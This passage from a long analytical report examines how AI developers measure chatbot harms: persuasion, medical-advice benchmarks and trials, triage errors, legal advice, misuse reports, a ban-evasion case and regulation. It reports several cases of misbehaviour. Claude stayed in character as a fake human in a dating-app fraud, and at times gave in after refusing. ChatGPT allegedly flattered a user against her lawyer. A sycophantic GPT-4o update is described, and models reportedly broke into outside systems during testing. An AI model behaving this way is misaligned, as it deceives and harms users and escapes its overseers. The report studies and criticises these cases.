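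Persuasion also usually does its damage more slowly than a biological weapon. Google cites the slower pace of harm, and society's ability to defend itself, as reasons not to recommend costlier protection against theft of a highly manipulative model. The fading effects in the 2026 experiments fit this view, and suggest that, of OpenAI's requirements, persuasion is most likely to fail the one that a risk be instantaneous or irremediable. It would be hard to argue that persuasion can't be measured.

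A change of opinion that disappears within ten months can still have permanent consequences if people act on it first. They may vote in an election the following week, or invest money with a fraudster and never get it back.

The rules OpenAI now relies on have also proved weak in practice. Nine days after it left persuasion to the Model Spec and its other product policies, it began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The old persuasion category might not have caught the sycophancy either, but a written rule is of little use unless models are tested against it. The Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model that reaches the "High" level for a tracked risk. OpenAI's announcement includes no equivalent condition for persuasion.

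A more basic limitation is that monitoring mostly targets people who break the rules, and no user breaks a rule when a chatbot sways someone who only wanted a summary. Scanning for manipulative language would not solve this, because the AI in the debating experiments persuaded people mainly by making many claims, and in the policy studies more manipulation did not change more minds.

A threshold for severe risk could miss the same cases. Google's threshold covers people who misuse a model to cause large-scale harm, and Google has no lower one for milder harm. One example of severe harm in OpenAI's 2026 framework is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If ten million people each became slightly more confident about something false, that would not count as an incident.

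Google tests models for manipulation before release and also plans to learn from monitoring afterwards, so a developer doesn't have to choose between the two. Accuracy may be the most useful thing to test. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell the difference. A developer could check the claims that its users can't by having each new model argue both sides of a few hundred questions, counting the false claims, and publishing the rate before anyone relies on the model's answers.

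## Research on medical, legal and financial advice from chatbots

People now ask chatbots about their symptoms, lawsuits and savings, and an inaccurate answer does the most damage when someone acts on it. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellbeing. The company has tested the quality of its models' medical answers in detail, but it has much less evidence about what happens to people who follow them.

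### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of medical answers, contains 5,000 simulated conversations that the company developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to HLTH (2025). Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model being tested writes the reply. Physicians wrote a separate checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all, or about ten per conversation. A reply earns up to 10 points for meeting a criterion, or loses points if the criterion describes something harmful. A grader based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model checks which criteria the reply meets, TechRound reports, and the result is a score between 0 and 1.

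Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight since lunch and asks whether an antacid will help. An invented checklist for grading the reply might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for asking whether the pain spreads to his arm or jaw, and 3 for using plain language, for a maximum of 18. It might subtract 8 for saying he probably has indigestion. A reply that tells him in plain language to call an ambulance but doesn't ask about the pain scores 13/18, or 0.72. If it also says he probably has indigestion, the score drops to 5/18, or 0.28.

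A reply that asks about his arm in plain language but never mentions an ambulance would still score 0.44. An average score therefore can't show how many replies left out the most important advice, and an average of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of replies are safe.

HealthBench is still a serious test. A researcher who works on MedHELM, another medical benchmark, told Fierce Healthcare that grading against physicians' criteria was a very good method (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). He also welcomed the publication of the conversations and criteria. Their release lets outsiders check much more of HealthBench than of OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in crisis.

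A harder successor, HealthBench Professional, covers the work of clinicians. About a third of its examples come from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 outside it, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Doctors who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, which adjusts scores for length. Some adjustment makes sense because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and a busy doctor may leave out points that would earn credit.

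OpenAI has also improved the model that most people get. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, performs about as well on OpenAI's health tests as the company's most advanced models. This benefits users if better scores lead to better decisions.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

OpenAI has studied the use of its models in clinics as well as their answers to medical questions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. The tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow light for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

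Penda randomly assigned its clinicians to work with or without the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of these visits. The table gives the results from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction |
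|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The error rates here are calculated from two figures in the paper, the share *r* by which the tool cut errors and the number of visits *N* for each error prevented. The rate without the tool is 1/(*Nr*). For treatment, *N* is 13.9 and *r* is 0.127, so by the raters' standard, 57% of visits had a treatment error without the tool and about half had one with it. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the same panel rated both groups.

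The patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study was too small to settle the question, because it would have needed about 25,000 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, and it had fewer than 8,000. Fewer than two in five patients answered the follow-up call.

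OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. The company deserves credit for measuring how patients fared and publishing an inconclusive result, but the abstract mentions only the reductions in errors and the clinicians' approval.

Korom and colleagues also found that good advice had little effect until clinicians acted on it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance, and clinicians left red alerts unresolved about as often as colleagues who were not shown them. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 13%.

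GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this is partly because clinicians with the tool had already revised their notes to pass a language model's checks. HealthBench also uses GPT-4.1 as its grader, so a high score may partly reflect how that model grades rather than the quality of the advice.

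The other result is that patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of the rest). Perhaps they had wanted the medicine and were satisfied when they got it. A developer that judged its chatbot's medical advice by users' satisfaction could repeat the mistake OpenAI made when it trained GPT-4o on users' approval.

### Why good answers may not help users

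Patients at Penda had a trained clinician between them and the model. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when people use chatbots without a clinician. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes their trial of nearly 1,300 people. Each person read a scenario written by doctors, such as one about a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath, and had to decide what might be wrong and what to do. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a method of their own choice, usually a search engine.

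Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when researchers gave chatbots the full scenario, the chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action 56% of the time. People who used the same chatbots identified a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. People without a chatbot identified a relevant condition more than 40% of the time. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that chatbot users were no better at choosing the right action than people without a chatbot.

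Part of the problem was what people told the chatbot. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had suddenly got "the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to seek help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. People also struggled to separate good suggestions from bad ones in the same reply, and some ignored a correct diagnosis.

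A model can do very well on a medical test and still do little for the public, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 60% of users mention the facts that matter, the model is right 95% of the time when they do, and 60% of the users who get a right answer recognise and accept it. If no other users end up with the right answer, the overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 34%. Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would add just over one percentage point, while raising the share of users who mention the right facts to 80% would add about 11.

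HealthBench tests only part of this process because each conversation ends with the model's reply. A checklist can reward the model for asking a good question, but nobody has to answer it or decide what to do. The criteria, which clinicians wrote, are a good guide to whether a reply is sound but not to whether a frightened person will understand it.

The Oxford participants were only imagining an illness. Real patients know their own symptoms better and have more reason to pay attention. The models were also from late 2024, and a newer one may ask better questions. But people with little medical knowledge will probably still find it hard to tell which details matter. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) warns that people with limited health literacy or little formal education may get systematically worse advice.

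### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its triage advice, which tells people how urgently they need care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor. ChatGPT Health had to answer each prompt with one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now.

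One study's best-known finding is that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions. In a further test of four classic emergencies, ChatGPT Health missed none.

| Emergency | Answers with too little urgency |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 32 |
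| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta | 0 of 128 |

Across all six conditions, the rate is 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% measures how often ChatGPT Health misses an emergency among real users, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers picked. The asthma result is still worrying, because ChatGPT Health repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, even when the test results pointed to failing lungs.

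It was also sometimes too cautious. About 65% of answers to patients who could safely have stayed at home told them to see a doctor, though none sent them to the emergency department, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Its suicide warnings were inconsistent. When a patient described suicidal thoughts and a method, a crisis message appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and vital signs, but in none of the 16 that included them.

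An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that the tool was built for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that access was limited while OpenAI worked on its safety. The second point corrects Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), which gave the tool about 40 million daily users. That number probably refers to health questions across all of ChatGPT.

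The objection about format has some support. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave other models an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended it in the first format and always did in the second. Two Claude models correctly recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

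But when the researchers ran the 60 original cases through six models, a more natural format did not improve accuracy overall. It was 82% with the original prompts and 79% when they rewrote each case as a patient might and let the model answer freely. On the four versions of the asthma and diabetes emergencies, the models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time with the original prompts and 50% of the time in free text. In all the free-text failures, the models advised care the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale has no same-day level. Whether that is a dangerous error depends on how quickly the patient gets worse, which can't be shown by a single letter on the scale.

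Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health, and they too tested only single messages. Neither study allowed follow-up questions, so OpenAI may be right that its product does better in a real conversation. But performance got worse in conversation in the Oxford trial, which is a reason to doubt OpenAI's claim. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a test of ChatGPT Health with real people.

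### Legal and financial advice

The same difficulty arises in law, where the outcome may not be clear for months. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life Insurance Company of America on terms that barred her from bringing it again. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) reports that she later raised concerns about the settlement with her lawyer. In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reopen the case.

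The insurer claims ChatGPT told her that her lawyer's correct advice was an attempt to gaslight her, the National Law Review reports. She dismissed the lawyer and filed at least 44 documents that, according to the complaint, served no legitimate legal purpose. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*). It also wants an order that would stop ChatGPT from giving legal advice to individuals.

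These are one side's allegations, but if they are true, ignorance of the law was not the main fault. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) blames the product's design rather than invented facts, arguing that OpenAI built ChatGPT without a firm point at which it would refuse to act as a lawyer. Sycophancy is at least as good an explanation, because ChatGPT allegedly confirmed what an unhappy client already suspected. A test of legal knowledge would not reveal that tendency, and Nippon notes in its own complaint that ChatGPT can pass a bar exam.

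The case also shows why a developer can't learn about all the harm by asking its users. Dela Torre might have rated ChatGPT highly throughout, even though Nippon had to pay for its defence and the courts had to deal with the filings.

People also consult chatbots about accounting and financial planning, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026). An accurate answer to a financial question can still be bad advice. Suppose a man asks where to invest $5,000, and a chatbot correctly explains that a broad share fund might return 7% a year. He doesn't mention that he owes $5,000 on a credit card at 22%. If he invests the money instead of clearing the debt, he can expect to gain $350 over the year and pay $1,100 in interest. The chatbot's reply would pass a question-and-answer test, but a good adviser would first have asked about his debts.

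Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments covered investment, but the model had a side to promote, so the results show very little about the quality of its everyday financial advice. To measure that quality, researchers would have to let people ask about their own finances and have qualified advisers review the answers and the decisions that followed.

### What the rules forbid and the products do

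OpenAI's usage rules, as quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*, restrict tailored advice "such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". But the company promotes ChatGPT as a way to understand test results, prepare for appointments and deal with insurance.

The distinction between explaining a test result and giving medical advice works for a general question, such as what a high potassium level means, but it is much harder to maintain when people upload their own results and ask what to do. OpenAI could still appeal to that distinction. In the ChatGPT Health study, however, the product was given prompts about what a patient's results might mean and how urgently to act, and it gave a personal recommendation with no professional involved.

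If the rule were enforced strictly, ChatGPT would have to refuse many such questions. That would protect some people from bad advice but leave others without any, especially those who can't afford a lawyer or live far from a doctor. A rule that the product doesn't follow has neither effect and mostly shifts responsibility to the user.

Other companies sell into the same market. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. That month ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, named medical use of AI chatbots the greatest health-technology hazard of the year, Science News reports. New York legislators have advanced a bill that would prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and allow people affected to sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The bill is narrower than a ban on advice, and it would do little for someone who knows that ChatGPT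 is not a doctor but trusts it anyway.

### Better answers or better outcomes?

The published record suggests that OpenAI has studied the quality of its models' medical advice much more than the effects of that advice. It has built two large benchmarks and uses them to compare successive models. The Penda study followed patients whose clinicians used a custom-built tool, but it treated the patients' health as a secondary question and was too small to answer it. Anthropic's research on distorted beliefs and decisions included conversations about health, but it could not follow people after the conversations ended. The evidence on law and finance, one lawsuit and a study of manipulation, is too limited to support a similar conclusion.

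It makes sense to start with benchmarks because they are quick and put nobody at risk, and a model that gives dangerous answers on them should not be tested on people. Adam Mahdi, who led the Oxford research, wants developers to also test medical chatbots with real users before release, much as drug companies run clinical trials. A developer might object that its models change too fast for this. The models in the Oxford trial were more than a year old when the results appeared in February 2026.

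That objection is weaker for a company than for a university. The Penda study took 11 weeks, and its results came out three months later. A developer doesn't need to repeat the whole trial for every update. If people leave out important symptoms when they talk to one model, they will probably do so with the next, so findings about users can still apply after the tested model is replaced. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji regards performance in real triage as the decisive test and thinks human clinicians currently have the advantage there.

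OpenAI is unusually well placed to run such a study. If one in a thousand of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week agreed to take part, it would have 230,000 participants. It could randomly give half of them a version that asks about missing symptoms before offering advice, with safeguards for emergencies in both groups. A week later, it could ask whether they had seen a doctor and what the doctor found. Some participants would not reply or would misremember, but the comparison would show whether follow-up questions help people get the right care, as OpenAI assumed in its response to the triage study.

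## Company reports on misuse of their products

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly publish reports on customers who seek help to defraud people, spread propaganda or break into computers. These reports are the best public source of information on trust and safety work, which developers cite in their own defence but mostly keep private.

### How companies find misuse

OpenAI began reporting on misuse of its products in February 2024 and had covered more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The latest edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These involved cybercrime, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, weapons work and attempts by rival developers to copy Claude.

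Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which helps organizations after a hack. Google can therefore start with a victim and look for signs of AI in the attack, whereas a company that can see only what happens on its own chatbot has to start with a suspicious account or a tip.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators review the activity, try to work out who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve Claude's safeguards. OpenAI works in much the same way. Both also share signs of an operation, such as web addresses, with other companies and the authorities.

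### A network of fake dating apps

Anthropic's main fraud case in 2026 concerns a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but Claude played about three quarters of the profiles users saw. Users had a limited number of messages and bought more with in-app coins. The studio also paid people to make video calls and follow users on social media, so that suspicious users would find a real person.

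In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and gave Apple and Google information about the apps.

The case is unusually well measured because the conversations ran through Claude. A scammer who only asks a chatbot to translate a few messages leaves much less evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used fake romances, investments and police fines. OpenAI says the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, but it doesn't know the total losses and couldn't verify the scammers' references to victims who lost thousands of dollars.

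Even in the dating case, Anthropic does not report how much users spent or how many were in distress. In a few of the conversations it sampled, users mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

### A hoax in Peruvian schools

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that tried to turn people in Latin America against Ukraine. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. The story reached the Polish press,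 and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

The operators also ran a fake think tank, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI rated the operation five on the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations from one to six by how far they spread. This was OpenAI's highest rating to date, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

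This rating covers the whole operation, and ChatGPT was only part of it. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Those reports are poor evidence of the operation's effects, because the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI checked the claims against public sources and couldn't confirm all of them.

An operation that relied much more heavily on AI had much less effect. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write and rewrite their articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake X accounts promoted them. Few real people seem to have read the articles, and Anthropic rated the operation two on the same scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from social media posts.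 Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the posting account's popularity seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

Counting the articles or posts that a model writes is a bad way to estimate harm. Companies deserve credit for rating reach instead, although reach isn't the same as persuasion. Anthropic also says it can no longer follow an operation once the material leaves Claude.

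### Does misuse take skill?

Much of the misuse in these reports requires no technical skill. In one of OpenAI's cases, criminals posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to fraud, and they most often used ChatGPT to translate messages. Hacking also takes less skill than it used to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI.

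Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that how well attackers coordinate AI tools, rather than their technical skill, now separates high-risk from low-risk ones. The September 2026 report found a lone activist, a criminal group and a state espionage operator using similar methods. None of its hacking cases depended on a wholly new technique.

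This evidence shows that some people can now do serious damage without much skill, but not what share of misuse unskilled people account for. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable or new. The 832 accounts are a better sample, though they include only people Anthropic caught. Anthropic also tries to judge how much more harm AI allowed an attacker to do, which requires guessing what the attacker would have managed without Claude.

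### What the reports leave out

The reports resemble a doctor's case studies, which can alert other doctors to a new disease but don't show how common it is. Forty networks in 20 months could mean that misuse is rare or that detection is poor. To know whether fraud with ChatGPT is getting worse, one would need the number of fraudulent accounts in each period, the total number of accounts, and an estimate of how many fraudulent accounts OpenAI missed.

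OpenAI has said that ChatGPT flags more scams than it fuels, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This may well be true, but the ratio doesn't help much in judging the harm, because one scammer can write to hundreds of people, while a person who checks a suspicious text message protects only one household.

Companies could estimate how much misuse they miss with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a company's own systems find 80 fraud networks in a year. Partners such as WhatsApp independently report 20, and the company had already found 12 of those, or 60%. If its systems catch 60% of all networks, there are about 80/0.6, or 133. The company and its partners together found 88, so they missed about 45. The number missed would probably be higher, because the company and its partners are both likely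 to spot the same careless networks. OpenAI and Anthropic already record which cases began with a tip. OpenAI's Cambodian case began with a tip from WhatsApp, and Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after researchers alerted it.

Losses are harder to establish, because victims pay through banks and messaging apps that the developer can't see. The reports mostly rely on what scammers told each other, and the figures can be unreliable. In one case, OpenAI converts a demand for 20.5 million Indonesian rupiah to $12,000, when it was worth about $1,200. Police complaints would be a useful check. The FBI issued a public warning about the fake lawyers, so some of their victims had probably come forward.

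The effect of bans is the easiest gap to fill, because companies can watch for banned users who return. Anthropic gives some discouraging examples. The operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude was back within days of being banned. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news used 29 accounts. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Banning him could stop him from using Claude to work on the system, but couldn't shut it down.

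Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, along with cases in which Claude at first refused a harmful request and then gave in. But readers can't tell what share of banned operators come back. Anthropic could publish the share it detects again within 90 days without helping criminals.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, and herself, DW reports. OpenAI's abuse detection systems had identified her ChatGPT account the previous June, and the company banned it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the ban and said its staff had considered telling the police.

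The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. According to The Standard, some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", SeekYourSounds reports, and the company judged that the account didn't meet it. OpenAI also said it tries to avoid over-enforcement, partly because a visit from the police can be distressing.

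OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. It learned that the attacker had evaded its ban by opening a second account only when the police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI promised to get better at catching banned users who return, to set up direct contacts with the Canadian authorities and to lower its threshold for alerting the police. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, said OpenAI would have reported the first account under the new rules, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. Sam Altman apologised to the town.

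OpenAI's systems found the account, and its staff argued about it almost eight months before anyone died, so it would be unfair to say the company ignored the danger. But some of those staff wanted to call the police at the time, so the criticism isn't just hindsight. The public hasn't seen the conversations, so outsiders can't judge which side had the better case.

O'Leary's assurance is less informative than it sounds, because a company that rewrites a rule after a disaster will make sure the new rule covers that disaster. The number of other people it covers matters more. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the users whom OpenAI would report under the new rule but not the old one is going to attack someone, and that a warning lets the police prevent half of those attacks. OpenAI would have to report 2,000 people to prevent one attack, and 1,998 of them would never have attacked anyone. Many people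 would accept that to prevent a mass shooting, but some of the 1,998 might be hurt in a confrontation with the police, and others might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have encouraged them to get help.

Both rates are invented, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published real ones to justify either threshold. It could start by asking the police what they found after each report and publishing the totals. It could also have outside threat assessment specialists review a sample of old cases, including those it decided not to report, without telling them the outcomes. Trust and safety staff have to make these decisions with or without this research, and in June 2025 they had to make one using a rule whose error rate nobody outside the company knew.

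### Malicious users and ordinary customers

Strauss and colleagues complained that developers mostly disclose malicious use, not ordinary commercial use, and this is still true of the misuse reports. All seven subjects in Anthropic's 2026 edition involve people who broke its rules. Some of the reported misuse also concerns the developer's own interests. Attempts to copy Claude mainly hurt Anthropic, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers a debate in which OpenAI has an obvious stake.

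But nobody should expect a report on fraud to cover emotional dependence. Developers have published elsewhere on harms that involve no malicious user, including OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis and Anthropic's study of false beliefs. Both came out after Strauss and colleagues made their complaint, which is now too strong as a claim about everything developers disclose. Still, developers report on misuse regularly and publish only occasional studies of other harms, which they may never repeat.

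Anthropic says the instructions that the studio behind the dating apps gave Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud, which was that the studio passed its characters off as human. Another company could run the same characters, label them as AI, and still charge lonely people for each message. A user who told one of them about a serious illness might get the same in-character reply. Because that company would have deceived nobody, it would probably never appear in a report on misuse, even if its customers grew just as attached and spent just as much.

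Anthropic found the problem by sampling the studio's conversations. It could do the same with honest companion apps where its contracts allow, and report how often Claude stays in character when a user is in distress.

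## Whether lawsuits and regulators drive the research

Anthropic could voluntarily check how Claude treats distressed users of companion apps. But developers have done much of their work on vulnerable users while families, states and regulators were pressing them to act. That pressure has clearly led to product changes, especially for teenagers. It is harder to show that the pressure has led to research, and it may have discouraged some.

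### Two years of lawsuits and announcements

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that a judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025 and rejected the argument that free speech law protected the chatbot's output. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. They promised new safety features for users under 18 and did not disclose any payment.

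The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for suicide, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Lépett az OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI says it should not be held liable for his death, Dataconomy reports.

The table shows the main events month by month. Two entries in the same row need not be connected.

| Month | Legal and political pressure | Research and product changes |
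|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies and Google | |
| March 2025 | | OpenAI and MIT publish their research on emotional reliance |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI says ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations |
| September 2025 | The FTC sends orders to seven chatbot companies | OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | OpenAI names a council on well-being and estimates how many users are in distress |
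| December 2025 | Attorneys general of 42 states write to technology companies | OpenAI tightens its rules for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | Character Technologies and Google agree to settle with Garcia | Anthropic publishes its study of distorted beliefs |
| April 2026 | A federal judge lets a suit over a murder-suicide proceed against OpenAI | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with nearly every US state | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
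| September 2026 | The FTC confirms a wider investigation of AI companies | OpenAI adds parental alerts about eating disorders |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes its first figures on teenagers' use |

Most of these cases are far from over. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that nine state courts will now consider similar claims, chiefly that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. California has combined many of the private suits into one proceeding. The April ruling decided only that the federal case could run alongside a related one in state court (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

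### What the law makes a developer find out

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over research it has already done, but it seldom makes the company do more. Meta's settlement with the states, which sets up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being, is an exception.

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm before and after release, and how they make money from engagement. This comes close to demanding research, because a company that has done none has to tell the FTC so, but the orders don't require it to start. The FTC issued them for a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. It does not appear to have published any findings, so outsiders can't tell what the companies answered.

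The FTC's newer inquiry could end in a lawsuit. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and the agency confirmed it on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC will look for unfair and deceptive practices and wants testimony from top executives. Elbadil's *تحقيق فيدرالي يستهدف أنتروبك وأوبن إيه آي بسبب مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي* says the FTC's demands run to more than 50 pages and focus on recent safety incidents, after AI models broke into outside systems during testing. The inquiry may therefore push developers to study frontier risk rather than everyday harms such as dependence.

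California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. People can sue over violations without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

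That number will be hard to interpret on its own. It could rise because more users are in crisis, because the chatbot has become better at detecting them, or because it refers more people who don't need help. The reports would be more useful if companies also estimated how many users showed signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI did in October 2025.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, monitor their models after release and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026. Developers can report only the incidents they know about, so the reporting duty achieves little without good monitoring.

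Mills also names laws on companion chatbots in New York and Connecticut. Some members of Congress want to keep minors off AI chatbots altogether, according to Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*. But at the end of September 2026, the Trump administration was still relying on existing federal law. None of these laws or proposals clearly requires a developer to find out whether its chatbot makes people lonelier or more dependent.

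### Which research came first

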